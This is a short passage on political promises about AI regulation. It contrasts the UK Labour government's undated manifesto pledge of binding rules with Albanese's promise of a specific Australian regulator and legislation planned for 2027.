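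A statement may also bind the person who makes it. In experiments on foreign policy, voters disapproved more of leaders who made a public threat and then backed down than of leaders who made no threat. Nobody appears to have tested whether the same is true of promises about AI. Britain's experience is discouraging, since Labour has yet to keep its manifesto promise of binding rules. The promise gave peers and MPs something to quote, but it set no date. Albanese has promised a particular regulator and his government plans to legislate in 2027, so Australians will find it much easier to tell if he breaks his promise.
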